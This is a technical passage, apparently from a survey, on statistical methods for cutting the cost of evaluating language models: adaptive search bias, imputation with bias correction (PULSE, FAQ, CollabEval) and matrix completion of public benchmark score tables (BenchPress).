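In an adaptive search, the missing responses are no longer random, because models with unlucky early answers get fewer runs. This biases even a plain average of the observed responses. For example, suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability 50%. It answers two questions, and the search drops it if both answers are wrong. Otherwise it answers two more. With probability ¼ it gets the first two wrong and scores 0. With probability ½ it gets one of them right and finishes with 50% on average, and with probability ¼ it gets both right and finishes with 75% on average. The expected sample mean is 43.75%, which is below the model's true accuracy of 50%.

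This hardly matters for picking a winner, unless the model dropped by bad luck is the best one. It matters a great deal for a published table of scores, which would understate the losers' scores and exaggerate the winner's lead. Running the winner on all the inputs it has not yet seen gives its exact average. For one of the 205 GSM8K prompts, this takes at most 0.5% of the runs needed to fill the full table.

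The bias can be much larger when the inputs also come in a particular order. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, prove that sample means are biased if inputs run from easy to hard, or the reverse, and some models are tested further down the list than others. They replayed 37 evaluations from WMT, an annual machine-translation contest, in which people had rated the output of about 15 systems on 570 texts. They scored the resulting rankings with a rank correlation that gives most weight to the top systems and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. A search that drops the weakest systems in stages scored 0.949 with texts in random order but 0.749 with the easiest texts first, because systems dropped early had high averages from easy texts alone.

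Imputation recovered most of this loss. Zouhar and colleagues filled in the missing scores using only offsets for the systems and texts, then averaged every system over the same texts. Suppose two equally good systems both score 90 and 80 on two easy texts, and only one goes on to two harder texts, where it scores 60 and 50. Its sample mean is 70, while the other system's is 85. The offsets fill the other system's gaps with 60 and 50, and both averages become 70. In the replays, imputation raised the score for the easy-first order from 0.749 to 0.912. It changed almost nothing in random order (0.950 instead of 0.949), so the benefit came from correcting for unequal difficulty rather than extra precision. With hard and quickly rated texts first, imputation raised the score from 0.930 to 0.956, slightly above the result for random order. The organisers of WMT 2026 have since used adaptive sampling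 in their live human evaluation.

More flexible imputation can add a bias of its own. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, correct for this inside the search with a method called PULSE. It uses the same rule as UCB-E to choose the next model, but a different estimate of each average. Each time model *i* gets a turn, PULSE predicts the unmeasured responses before drawing a new input *t*. The estimate from that turn is

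$$\hat{s}_i=\frac1N\Bigl[\sum_{j\in O}x_{ij}+\lambda\sum_{j\in U}\hat{x}_{ij}+|U|\,\bigl(x_{it}-\lambda\hat{x}_{it}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where *O* is the set of inputs already measured, *U* is the set of the other |*U*| inputs, and $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is a predicted response. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and should fall when the predictions are poor.

Suppose there are ten questions. The model has answered four, three of them correctly, and the factorisation gives it a probability of 0.8 on each of the other six. It would actually get three of those six right, so its real average is 0.6. Plain imputation gives (3 + 4.8)/10 = 0.78. With λ = 1, PULSE gives 0.9 if the new answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. Both are equally likely, so the estimate averages 0.6. A single estimate is very noisy, and PULSE averages the estimates from all of a model's turns. That average can still be too low for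 a model that the search drops early, as in the example with two questions, so the proof bounds the error for every possible number of turns.

Tolochinsky and colleagues replayed searches for the best of about 2,200 models on two sets of questions, one of 12,000 and one of 9,500, repeating each search 500 times. To identify the best model with 95% probability, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer runs than UCB-E, and it took about 60 seconds of computation. A version that treated imputed responses as real ones did worst in every test, below UCB-E without imputation.

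UCB-E-LRF succeeded even though it also counts imputed responses as real when it computes averages. But it gives extra runs to models with uncertain predictions and measures their most uncertain entries, which can reveal prediction errors. The version that failed chose inputs at random and added the usual bonus based only on the number of runs, much like the variant that did badly for Zhou and colleagues. Nobody has yet compared PULSE directly with UCB-E-LRF. PULSE also started with question vectors learned from the complete results of another 2,200 older models, and the 46% doesn't count the runs that produced those results.

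Both sets of replays also leave out model loading time. After its first round, PULSE made 400,000 runs in batches of 64, or 6,250 batches. If every batch required a different model and each model took 50 seconds to load, loading alone would take 87 hours, compared with 31 hours to load all 2,200 models once. Larger batches would reduce switching, but Zhou and colleagues found that batches of 128 made the search clearly worse, especially on hard tables. This problem doesn't arise if the rows are prompts for a single model.

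### Choosing which inputs to run

An evaluator with one new model and full results for older ones can save runs by choosing which inputs to run the new model on. In *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering*, Zhong, Yi and Ye (2025) first run the new model on the questions that divided the older models most evenly, since a question that every model gets right doesn't tell them apart. They then find the older models whose answers most resemble the new model's, add questions that separate those models from one another, and repeat until the budget runs out.

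The sample mean on these questions is a poor estimate of the target's score. If a test has 60 questions that nearly every model gets right and 40 that divide them, a target that runs only on the 40 and gets 20 right has a sample mean of 50%, but its true average is about 80%. The second stage imputes the target's results on the questions it didn't run. For questions that barely divided the older models, it uses those models' average. For the others, it uses the target's answers to the three most similar measured questions. If no measured questions are similar enough, it uses the answers of the older models most like the target. It also uses information from related subjects.

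Zhong and colleagues tested this method on 395 models, using the oldest three-quarters to predict the rest. With 10 to 50% of the questions, its estimates of scores on individual subjects were the most accurate of the five methods they compared. A much simpler method came close. It groups questions by how older models answered them, runs one question from each group and weights the answer by the size of the group. In a small preliminary test with 11 target models, grouping questions this way gave an average error of 3.5 points, compared with 21 points when grouping them by the meaning of their text. The two-stage method took 25 seconds of computation per model.

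However, it has no safeguard against a target that behaves unlike any older model. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) introduces FAQ, which provides one by choosing each question with a known probability. FAQ favours questions whose answers are hard to predict and those that reveal most about the new model's vector. If the predicted chance of a right answer is *q*, the ideal probability of choosing the question is proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so a question with a 50% chance comes up about 3.6 times as often as one with a 98% chance. To offset this preference, FAQ divides each prediction error by the probability of choosing that question, then uses the result to correct the average.

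In replays on 2,200 newer models, FAQ's confidence intervals were as narrow as those from up to five times as many randomly chosen questions, and they contained the true score close to the intended 95% of the time. The gain over the best competing method was 1.8 to 2.4 times. These figures rely on complete results for 2,200 older models. When only 0.1% of those results were available, the gain was small, and at the two largest budgets it disappeared. The proof requires that FAQ be allowed to ask the same question twice, and Wu and colleagues warn that improvised changes to prevent repeats can make the intervals invalid.

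FAQ also requires the evaluator to fix the number of questions in advance. If the evaluator instead stops as soon as the interval looks narrow enough, the interval can miss the true score too often. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, construct intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. They tested several ways of choosing questions on artificial data, and none was best in every case. Choosing uniformly at random was competitive and sometimes beat the adaptive rules. With one of their two kinds of interval, this was true even when the adaptive rule knew the exact chance of a right answer to every question. Their analysis suggests that this is because, when a rule almost never chooses some questions, the occasional answer to one of them must be given a very large weight, which keeps the interval wide.

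## Estimating average scores and correcting the bias of imputation

Uniform random sampling also suits estimating the average scores of a few new models, which is a more common task than finding the best of hundreds. A developer who tests each new version of a model needs its average score and a margin of error. Averaging the completed row gives an estimate that can be off by an unknown amount. CollabEval, which Fisch and colleagues published in July 2026, uses the measured responses to correct that estimate.

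### Why the completed row misleads

Suppose a model runs on 100 randomly chosen prompts out of 1,000 and gets 62 right, so its sample mean is 0.62. A completion method predicts its score on every prompt, and the predictions average 0.60 on the 100 measured prompts and 0.55 on all 1,000. The predictions for the 900 unmeasured prompts therefore total 550 − 60 = 490. Plain imputation adds the 62 correct answers to this total, which gives an estimated average score of 552/1,000 = 0.552.

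On the measured prompts, however, the predictions were 0.02 too low. The other 900 predictions come from the same method, so they are probably too low as well. If they are also 0.02 too low on average, plain imputation underestimates the model's average score by 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. This error stays the same as the test grows, while the random error of the sample mean shrinks. With 100 of 1,000 prompts, the sample mean has a standard error of 0.049, so plain imputation may well be more accurate. With 10,000 of 100,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.005, and the bias of 0.018 is more than three times as large. A small trial can therefore make plain imputation look better than it will be on a large test.

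The margin of error is wrong too. In *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) trace the failures of analyses that use predicted data to bias in the predictions and to variance that the analyst ignores. They stress that accurate predictions can still have either problem. Here, treating all 1,000 values as measurements overstates the number of measurements tenfold. Predictions also vary less than real right-or-wrong marks. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.29, the usual formula applied to all 1,000 values gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.552 ± 0.016. The 100 real measurements alone give 0.62 ± 0.080, which is five times as wide.

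### The correction

The remedy is to estimate the average prediction error on the measured prompts and add it to the average prediction. For model *i*, with *N* prompts in total and a set *O* of *n* measured ones, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat x_{ij}+\frac1n\sum_{j\in O}\bigl(x_{ij}-\hat x_{ij}\bigr),$$

where $x_{ij}$ is a measured score and $\hat x_{ij}$ a predicted one. In the example this is 0.55 + 0.02 = 0.57.

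The same sum can be written as 0.62 − (0.60 − 0.55). In this form, the estimate starts from the sample mean and adjusts for which prompts happened to be sampled. The model's predicted average is 0.05 higher on the 100 prompts than on the full set, which suggests that the sample was easier for it, so the estimate is 0.05 below the sample mean.

The second form also shows why bad predictions can't bias the estimate. Over many random draws of 100 prompts, the average prediction on the drawn prompts equals the average prediction on all 1,000, so the bracket is zero on average, whatever the predictions are. If a method predicts 0.5 for every prompt, the bracket is exactly zero and the estimate is the sample mean. Predictions that run opposite to the true scores make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

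Machine learning researchers call this estimator prediction-powered inference, a name Angelopoulos and colleagues gave it in 2023. Their version averages the predictions over only the unmeasured prompts, which in the example gives 490/900 + 0.02 = 0.564. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, point out that leaving out the measured prompts can make the estimate less precise when the predictions are good. Averaging over all prompts, as CollabEval does, gives an estimator that statisticians have used for missing data since the 1990s. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, also relate the method to older methods in survey sampling, where researchers know some facts about everyone but can interview only a few people.

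### Cross-fold completion

The argument assumes that the predictions were made without using the responses they are checked against. Fitting a completion method to all the measured responses violates this assumption. For example, iterative SVD leaves measured entries at their measured values, so its errors on them would all be zero, making the correction zero too.

One solution is to fit the predictor on half of the measured responses and check it on the other half, but then each half does only one of the two jobs. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use every response for both. CollabEval adapts their method to a response matrix:

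1. Take all prompts on which at least one target model has run, and divide them at random into *K* groups, called folds. The default is ten.
2. For one fold, hide the responses of every target model to its prompts, but keep those of the anchor models.
3. Complete the table and record the predictions for the hidden responses.
4. Do the same for the other folds, so that each measured response gets a prediction from a table that didn't contain it.
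5. For each response that nobody measured, average the *K* predictions.

Zrnic and Candès compared their method with simple splitting by estimating how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. They had satellite images of the whole region and verified labels for a few hundred plots. Their method gave narrower intervals than splitting, and the intervals varied less from one random division of the data to the next.

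More folds leave more responses in the table for each fit but require more fits. In CollabEval, the number of folds hardly matters. With half of the responses measured, the intervals were 12.6% narrower than the sample mean's with two folds and 12.5% narrower with ten.

### The tuning weight and the interval

If the predictions are poor, adjusting for them adds noise. CollabEval therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

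$$\hat\theta_i=\bar x_O-\lambda\,\bigl(\bar{\hat x}_O-\bar{\hat x}_{\text{all}}\bigr),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,\hat x)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat x)} .$$

Here $\bar x_O$ is the sample mean, and the two averages in the bracket are of the predictions on the measured prompts and on all prompts. In the example, a weight of 1 gives 0.57, 0.8 gives 0.58, and 0 gives the sample mean of 0.62. If the predictions are unrelated to the scores, the covariance and the weight are both close to zero. If the predictions order the prompts correctly but halve the differences between their scores, the weight is 2, which restores the scale. Van der Laan and van der Laan show that replacing the single weight with a rising step function can reduce the error further when the relation between predictions and scores is curved.

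The confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta_i\pm z\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}-\Bigl(\frac1n-\frac1N\Bigr)\lambda^2\hat s^2}\;,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the measured scores, $\hat s^2$ is the variance of the predictions, and *z* is 1.645 for a 90% interval. With a weight of 1 and predictions whose standard deviation is 0.29, the interval in the example is 0.57 ± 0.066, compared with ±0.080 for the sample mean.

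The tuned weight is itself an estimate, which adds error. Mani and colleagues calculated this added error exactly for normally distributed scores and an unlimited supply of unmeasured items. Tuning reduces the overall error only if the correlation between predictions and scores exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 measured responses and 0.10 for 100. Below that threshold, the estimate is slightly worse than the sample mean. If the predictions are uncorrelated with the scores, the variance rises by 5% for 20 responses and 1% for 100.

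They also warn against computing the weight from the same responses that enter the average, which can bias the estimate slightly and make the interval too narrow. CollabEval does this, since its folds keep the predictions separate from the responses but not the weight. The formula for the interval subtracts a quantity that is never negative, so the interval can't be wider than the sample mean's, even when the estimate is less accurate. On a protein dataset with 20 labels, Mani and colleagues found that intervals of this kind contained the true average only 87% of the time, less often than the sample mean's did. This matters little with a few hundred responses per model, but an evaluator with only 20 should probably use the sample mean.

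### How much data the correction saves

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between predicted and true scores. Each score has a part that the weighted prediction explains and a remainder. With the best weight the two are uncorrelated, and their variances are $\rho^2s^2$ and $(1-\rho^2)s^2$. The explained part is available for all *N* prompts, but the remainder only for the *n* = *pN* measured ones. The variance of the estimate is therefore

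$$\frac{\rho^2s^2}{N}+\frac{(1-\rho^2)s^2}{n}=\frac{s^2}{n}\bigl[\,1-(1-p)\,\rho^2\,\bigr].$$

The sample mean has variance $s^2/n$, so the term in square brackets is the factor that multiplies the variance. The width of the interval is multiplied by the square root of this factor, and the factor's reciprocal is how many times as much data the sample mean would need for the same precision. At *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, the factor is 1 − 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.676, so the interval is 18% narrower, and the sample mean would need 1.48 times as much data to match it.

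| Correlation ρ | Narrower interval at *p* = 0.1 | Equivalent data | Narrower interval at *p* = 0.5 | Equivalent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 1.09 times | 2% | 1.05 times |
| 0.6 | 18% | 1.48 times | 9% | 1.22 times |
| 0.8 | 35% | 2.36 times | 18% | 1.47 times |
| 0.9 | 48% | 3.69 times | 23% | 1.68 times |

A threefold saving at *p* = 0.1 would require a correlation of about 0.86, meaning the predictions explain 74% of the variance in single scores. Right-or-wrong marks are often too noisy to predict that accurately. In the earlier example with 90% and 50% questions, even knowing the exact chances explained only 19% of the variance, which at *p* = 0.1 is equivalent to having 1.21 times as much data.

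A more sophisticated estimator wouldn't help much either. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied binary scores and predictions, with the measured items chosen at random. They proved that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the one with the ideal weight, unless it also models how scores depend on the content of the prompts. The saving can't exceed a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, however many unmeasured items there are.

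Dorner and colleagues were mainly interested in AI judges that grade other models' answers, but their theorem holds for any predictor. If the predicted marks match the true ones at least half the time but no more often than the tested model answers correctly, the correction is worth at most twice the data. For a model that gets 90% of questions right, the predictions must match more than 90% of its marks before the saving can pass that limit. A high match rate doesn't guarantee a saving, since predicting "right" for every question matches 90% of the marks and saves nothing. They prove a similar limit for predictions that are probabilities. These limits are a serious obstacle to saving runs on the strongest models, whose few mistakes are hard to predict.

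### Results on five datasets

Fisch and colleagues tested CollabEval by replay on five datasets.

| Dataset | What one score records | Target models | Anchor models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | An AI judge's comparison with a baseline reply | The 17 newest | 204 |
| MMLU | A right or wrong multiple-choice answer | 6 | 102 |
| Attributed Question Answering (AQA) | Whether an answer is correct and its evidence supports it | 2 at a time | 19 |
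| WMT24++ | An automatic rating of a translated paragraph | 2 of 15 systems in each of 55 languages | The other 13 in each language |
| SWE-bench | Whether a patch resolves a software issue | 1 or 2 at a time | 11 or 10 |

In each of 10,000 trials, they drew a new set of prompts from the dataset with replacement, and they used the averages on the original dataset as the true values. The 90% intervals contained the true average close to 90% of the time, even with less than a fifth of the responses measured. When only a small fraction of the responses was measured, the intervals were on average more than 20% narrower than those of the sample mean, and more than 30% narrower on AQA. With half of the responses measured, they were still roughly 10 to 20% narrower. CollabEval needed about 45% of the responses to match the precision that the sample mean reached with 60%.

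These figures agree with the variance formula if the correlation is about 0.65. An interval 20% narrower at *p* = 0.1 implies a correlation of 0.63 and is equivalent to having 1.56 times as much data. Using 45% of the responses to match the result from 60% implies a correlation of 0.67. The typical saving is therefore between a quarter and somewhat over a third of the runs, and about half on AQA. The gain peaked when 10 to 20% of the responses were available. With fewer, there is too little data to learn how a new model relates to the anchors, and with more, there are fewer missing responses to fill in.

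These savings are similar in size to those from AI judges. Dorner and colleagues report that, in earlier studies that corrected the judges' scores in the same way, the gain was rarely equivalent to having more than 1.5 times as much data and never to having twice as much.

Plain imputation used the same completion algorithm and had the smaller variance, but its intervals contained the true average too rarely. On some datasets its squared error was larger than the sample mean's. A third method kept the correction but replaced the completion with each prompt's average score among the anchors. It did worse than CollabEval, which makes sense because the anchors' average reflects how hard a prompt is but not which anchors the new model resembles.

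The correction works with any completion algorithm that is stable enough. Fisch and colleagues compared four algorithms with half of the responses measured. The table shows how much narrower the intervals were with each algorithm than with the sample mean.

| Dataset | Iterative SVD | Neural network | Nuclear norm | Item response theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24++ | 12.9% | 12.6% | 9.5% | – |
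| AQA | 17.3% | 19.1% | 15.4% | – |
| MMLU | 10.6% | 15.0% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 11.5% | 9.5% | 5.9% | – |
| SWE-bench | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.6% | 5.9% |
| Average | 12.5% | 13.5% | 10.2% | 3.8% |

The average for item response theory covers only the two datasets with right-or-wrong scores. The neural network had the best average and a useful lead on MMLU, where its 15.0% is equivalent to having 1.38 times the data, compared with 1.25 times for iterative SVD. However, its results varied more between datasets when fewer responses were available, and Fisch and colleagues preferred iterative SVD because it is fast, simple and consistent. An evaluator could choose an algorithm in advance by testing the candidates on anchor models. Trying several on a new model and reporting the narrowest interval would favour intervals that are too narrow by chance.

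### Comparing two new models

The accuracy of a single model's estimated average depends on how many responses it has and how well the predictions fit them. With plenty of anchors, those predictions depend mostly on the anchor rows, so it matters little which prompts the other target models ran on. Giving each target model its own random subset of prompts therefore works as well for estimating single averages as giving them all the same random subset.

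The choice does matter for the difference between two target models. Suppose their scores have the same variance $s^2$ and a correlation of *r* across prompts. Without imputation, the variance of the difference between their sample means is

$$\frac{2s^2(1-r)}{n}\ \text{ for a shared subset},\qquad \frac{2s^2(1-pr)}{n}\ \text{ for separate subsets}.$$

When two models answer the same subset of prompts, much of the sampling error cancels in the difference between their average scores. Less of it cancels with separately drawn subsets, which overlap only by chance. If the models' scores have a correlation of *r* = 0.5 across prompts and each model answers a fraction *p* = 0.1 of the prompts, sharing the subset makes the confidence interval for the difference 27% narrower before any imputation.

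Imputation reduces the advantage of sharing a subset between models, because the predictions already adjust for how hard each draw was. If the predictions captured everything that two models have in common, the remaining errors would be unrelated and sharing would gain nothing. In practice, the results of two new models often differ from the predictions in the same way, for instance because both models can solve a kind of problem that the anchors couldn't. These common errors cancel only when the models share a subset.

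Fisch and colleagues found the narrowest intervals when they combined shared subsets with CollabEval. At small observed fractions, these intervals were on average more than 30% narrower than those from sample means on separate subsets. Part of this reduction comes from sharing the prompts, which requires no imputation. Shared and separate subsets are equivalent for estimating the difference between a target and an anchor model, because the anchor has a response for every prompt that the target ran on.

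CollabEval also chooses new weights to estimate the difference between two averages, since the weights that suit each average separately are not generally the best for comparing them. The estimated difference may therefore not equal the difference between the two reported averages.

### What the intervals guarantee

The theorem behind the intervals is asymptotic, so coverage approaches 90% as the numbers of prompts and measured responses grow, and tests are needed to check whether a given number is enough. Some guarantees hold for any sample size, but their intervals can be too wide to be useful. For FAQ, which chooses questions adaptively and applies a similar correction, Wu and colleagues calculated that one simple guarantee of this kind gives a 95% interval of ±1.57 after 1,200 questions, although accuracy lies between 0 and 1.

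The theorem also requires a stable completion algorithm, meaning one whose predictions converge as the table grows. Fisch and colleagues outline why iterative SVD should meet this condition, but they rely on their coverage tests rather than a full proof. If the scores don't follow a low-rank pattern, the intervals remain valid but are about as wide as those from the sample mean.

Each interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value for one model, so on average one or two of the intervals for AlpacaEval's 17 target models will miss. To have a 90% chance that all 17 are correct at once, the intervals must be about two-thirds wider under the standard adjustment, an increase several times larger than the gain from imputation.

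CollabEval treats the prompts as a sample from a wider population, such as all the requests that users might make, and estimates the average over that population, so its intervals have some width even when a model has run on every prompt. Wu and colleagues instead estimate a leaderboard score, which is an average over a fixed set of questions. In the example, the interval would be ±0.061 instead of ±0.066 if the goal were to estimate the average over only the 1,000 prompts. The distinction matters more when a larger fraction of responses is observed, because a full run determines a leaderboard score exactly.

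The evaluator must also choose the measured prompts at random. If an adaptive search picks them, or results are reported selectively, the average prediction error on the measured prompts no longer represents the error on the rest.

The correction applies only to averages. In the example, it adds 0.02 to the average over 1,000 prompts but doesn't show which predictions were too low. Adding 0.02 to every prediction would give the corrected average but leave nearly all the error in individual predictions. The correction therefore doesn't help a search that compares completed rows, like the one for image classifiers.

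### Tables without anchor models

CollabEval's folds remove a prompt from the rows of all target models at once, so only the anchors' responses provide information specific to that prompt. If every model in the collection is a target, as in collaborative probing, the prompt's column is empty.

Iterative SVD can still run on such a table, but it gets no information about the hidden prompts. It fills each gap with the model's average, so all the hidden columns start identical. Each round treats identical columns the same way, so every prompt in the fold ends up with the same prediction for a given model. These predictions don't vary with the real scores, so the tuning weight should be close to zero and the estimate close to the sample mean. The estimate is still valid, but imputation hasn't reduced the number of evaluations needed.

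A possible solution is to treat one model at a time as the target and all the others as anchors. The theory allows gaps in the anchor rows, so the other models' responses to a hidden prompt could stay in the table. This would take two completions per model, one for each fold, so 1,500 models would need 3,000 completions instead of two. Comparing two models would require hiding the responses of both, and there are more than a million pairs, so such comparisons would be practical only for a few close contenders. Fisch and colleagues tested only tables with well-measured anchors, so the gain from anchors that are 96% empty is unknown.

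It may be simpler to run a few models, called anchors, on every input. With 8,000 inputs, running 20 anchors requires 160,000 runs, a third as many as running 1,500 models on 4% of the inputs. Fisch and colleagues found that even a very small set of anchors reduced the variance, and that more anchors reduced it further. Anchors chosen at random did slightly better than the highest-scoring models, and the lowest-scoring models did worst.

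When no model has run on a test yet, estimates can draw on results from another test. Wu and colleagues did this for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They estimated each question's vector from MMLU-Pro questions with similar text and took the models' vectors from their MMLU-Pro results. The intervals were as narrow as uniform sampling would give with up to 1.32 times as many questions. The researchers expect no improvement over uniform sampling for a new model with no earlier results or related information.

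## Evidence from public score tables with gaps

The gaps in a public score table are not random. Developers choose which benchmarks to run on a new model and which results to announce, and leaderboard maintainers add scores for the models that interest them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how well matrix completion works on such a table, using a predictor they call BenchPress.

### Gathering and filtering the scores

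The score collection began with a few widely discussed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and drew on each one's announcement, system card, technical report and Hugging Face page. These documents usually list competitors' scores too, so the same sources were read for every newly mentioned model until no new names appeared. Scores from a fixed list of leaderboards were then added. In May 2026 the collection covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores for 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs.

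Merging variants of the same model or benchmark left 181 models, 304 benchmarks and 4,177 scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least 8 models, which produced the table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks used in the earlier sections, with 23.3% of its entries present. These minimums are a judgement call and affect the results somewhat. The median error is 4.9 points with no minimum, 4.6 with the chosen ones and 3.8 if each benchmark must have scores for at least 16 models, so the main figures describe fairly well-documented models and benchmarks.

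When sources disagreed, release announcements took precedence, followed by system cards, technical reports, model cards and finally leaderboards. The table therefore tends to keep a developer's own score over an independent one. It is unclear how many scores this affects, because the paper says in one place that about half of the scores come from outside the model's developer, and in another that about four in five come from the developer's own materials.

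### Seven transforms and twelve methods

To choose a predictor, Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined seven ways of rescaling the scores with twelve ways of filling the gaps. They hid a large share of each model's known scores (half, according to the paper's main description), predicted them from the rest of the table, and repeated this with 30 splits. The table below compares the twelve methods on the logit scale. The percentage error is the size of the miss divided by the true score, so predicting 55 for a score of 50 is a 10% error.

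| Method | Median percentage error | Hidden scores predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on similar models | 7.8% | 72% |
| Factorisation with offsets, rank 2 | 7.8% | 100% |
| Regression on similar benchmarks | 8.0% | 79% |
| Soft-Impute, rank 2 | 8.5% | 100% |
| Average of the nearest models | 9.4% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 9.7% | 100% |
| Factorisation without negative numbers | 10.1% | 100% |
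| Nuclear norm | 11.0% | 100% |
| Average of the nearest benchmarks | 11.2% | 100% |
| Model's average, adjusted for the benchmark | 11.8% | 100% |
| Factorisation without offsets | 13.1% | 100% |
| Benchmark's average | 15.6% | 100% |

The two regression methods give no prediction when too few models or benchmarks overlap with the target, so their errors cover only the better-supported scores. A factorisation that does equally well while predicting all the scores is therefore stronger. BenchPress uses this factorisation with a penalty of 0.1 and averages the results of ten random starts. Its median error is 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 for predicting each benchmark's average.

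The offsets seem to help, but they can't explain the whole difference between the two factorisations, because Soft-Impute has no model offsets either and did almost as well as the winning factorisation. Rescaling mattered less than the choice of method. With the winning factorisation, the error was 7.8% on the logit scale, 8.3% on the original scale and 9.7% on a logarithmic scale, which compresses the differences between high scores.

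A language model can also predict missing scores. For each hidden score, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the target model's known scores and those of the five most similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when the prompt included the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it included only labels. GPT-5.5 may have done better with the names partly because it recalled published scores, which it could not do for unpublished results.

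The factorisation also works on other tables. On one built from HELM, a leaderboard whose maintainers run the models themselves, its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for predicting each benchmark's median. On Every Eval Ever, a large collection of published results, its median error was also 2.9 points, compared with 7.0 for the same baseline. On an August 2026 update of the original table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, its median error was 4.4 points.

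### What the median leaves out

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report the median error, 4.6 points, because a few large errors would dominate an average. The median is a reasonable measure of typical accuracy, especially since a few columns contain contest ratings in the thousands, where an error of 100 is unremarkable. But half of the errors are larger than the median, and it would be the same whether those errors were 6 points or 60. Someone who skips a benchmark because the predicted score looks fine also needs to know how often predictions are far off.

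The 90% prediction intervals are about 27 points wide, and the 95% intervals about 35. If the errors followed a bell curve with a median size of 4.6 points, a 90% interval would be about 22 points wide. Prediction accuracy also varies by a factor of about 40 between models. The median percentage error was below 15% for 74 of the 84 models and, in a similar test, for 35 of the 49 benchmarks.

### Running five benchmarks instead of all of them

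A developer with a small budget could run a few benchmarks and predict the scores on the others. To find a good set, Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with no benchmarks and repeatedly added the one that lowered the overall error most. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many academic fields), the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. With these five, the median error fell to 3.93 points. Replacing three of them with coding and mathematics tests made the set cheaper but raised the median error to 4.55 points. Searching all 142,506 combinations of five from the 30 most promising benchmarks produced the same set as the step-by-step search.

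The figure of 3.93 understates the prediction error because it includes the five measured scores as predictions with zero error. A model in the table has 31 scores on average, so if all five are among them, about 16% of its errors are automatically zero. The reported median is then roughly the 40th percentile of the errors on the scores that were actually predicted. The search also used the same table to choose the five benchmarks and to measure the error, so some of their advantage may be luck. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the result as a reconstruction of the current table and advise repeating the search for any other table. The 3.93 is also not directly comparable with the 4.6 from the contest, where other models' rows also had hidden scores.

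### Rankings and small gaps

Predicted scores can be several points off and still rank models correctly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared pairs of models on the same benchmark, where at least one of the two scores was predicted.

| Smallest true gap counted | Pairs in the right order | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Any gap | 83.8% | 589,830 |
| 1 point | 86.3% | 561,283 |
| 2 points | 88.0% | 531,498 |
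| 5 points | 92.1% | 454,090 |

Requiring a gap of at least five points removes 135,740 pairs, almost a quarter of the total. Multiplying the percentages by the numbers of pairs gives about 494,000 correct pairs in all and 418,000 with a gap of at least five points. That leaves about 76,000 correct among the removed pairs, an accuracy of 56%, which is not much better than tossing a coin. This estimate is rough because the percentages are medians over benchmarks.

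Leading models often score within a few points of each other. On AIME 2025, a mathematics exam with 30 questions, a gap of five points is one or two questions. Suppose two models are two points apart, one score is measured, and the prediction error for the other follows a bell curve with a median size of 4.6 points. The prediction would then put the models in the wrong order nearly four times in ten. Errors for strong models tend to be smaller than average, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the completed table recovered only 72.4% of the models that belonged in the top tenth of each benchmark's ranking. This is accurate enough to choose which models to test further, but not to decide which is best.

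### Estimating which predictions to trust

BenchPress also uses a small neural network to estimate how large each error is likely to be. The network's inputs measure how much the prediction changes under other penalties and under twelve other configurations from the contest, and how well the table supports the prediction. Measures of support include the number of scores the model and the benchmark have, how widely the benchmark's scores vary, and whether a closely correlated model or benchmark exists. The network learns from errors on hidden scores in the other splits, so its training data never includes the error it has to estimate.

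The risk estimates separate more accurate predictions from less accurate ones. The median error was 1.8 points among the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated risk, 2.5 among the lowest 40%, and 3.1 among the lowest 60%. BenchPress also groups past predictions by estimated risk and counts how many fell within a chosen number of points of the true score. It uses these counts to give new predictions with a similar risk a trust probability.

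Zeng and Papailiopoulos compute the intervals with conformal prediction, which sets their width from past errors without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. They divide each error in the other splits by its estimated risk and find the value that 90% of these ratios stay below. If that value is 3.4, a predicted score of 70 with an estimated risk of 4 gets an interval of 70 ± 13.6. The combined evidence improves the ranking of predictions by risk but hardly narrows the intervals, which average 27.0 points wide, compared with 27.4 when the network uses only disagreement.

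The paper gives a coverage table for its 80% intervals but not for its 90% intervals. To check coverage, it held out ten scores from each of 23 benchmarks that had at least 30 scores. The 80% intervals contained 79.8% to 80.0% of the held-out scores. They were 32 points wide when 5 other scores on the benchmark were visible, and 23 points wide when 20 were visible. These benchmarks are among the best documented in the score table, so the result is weak evidence about sparse ones.

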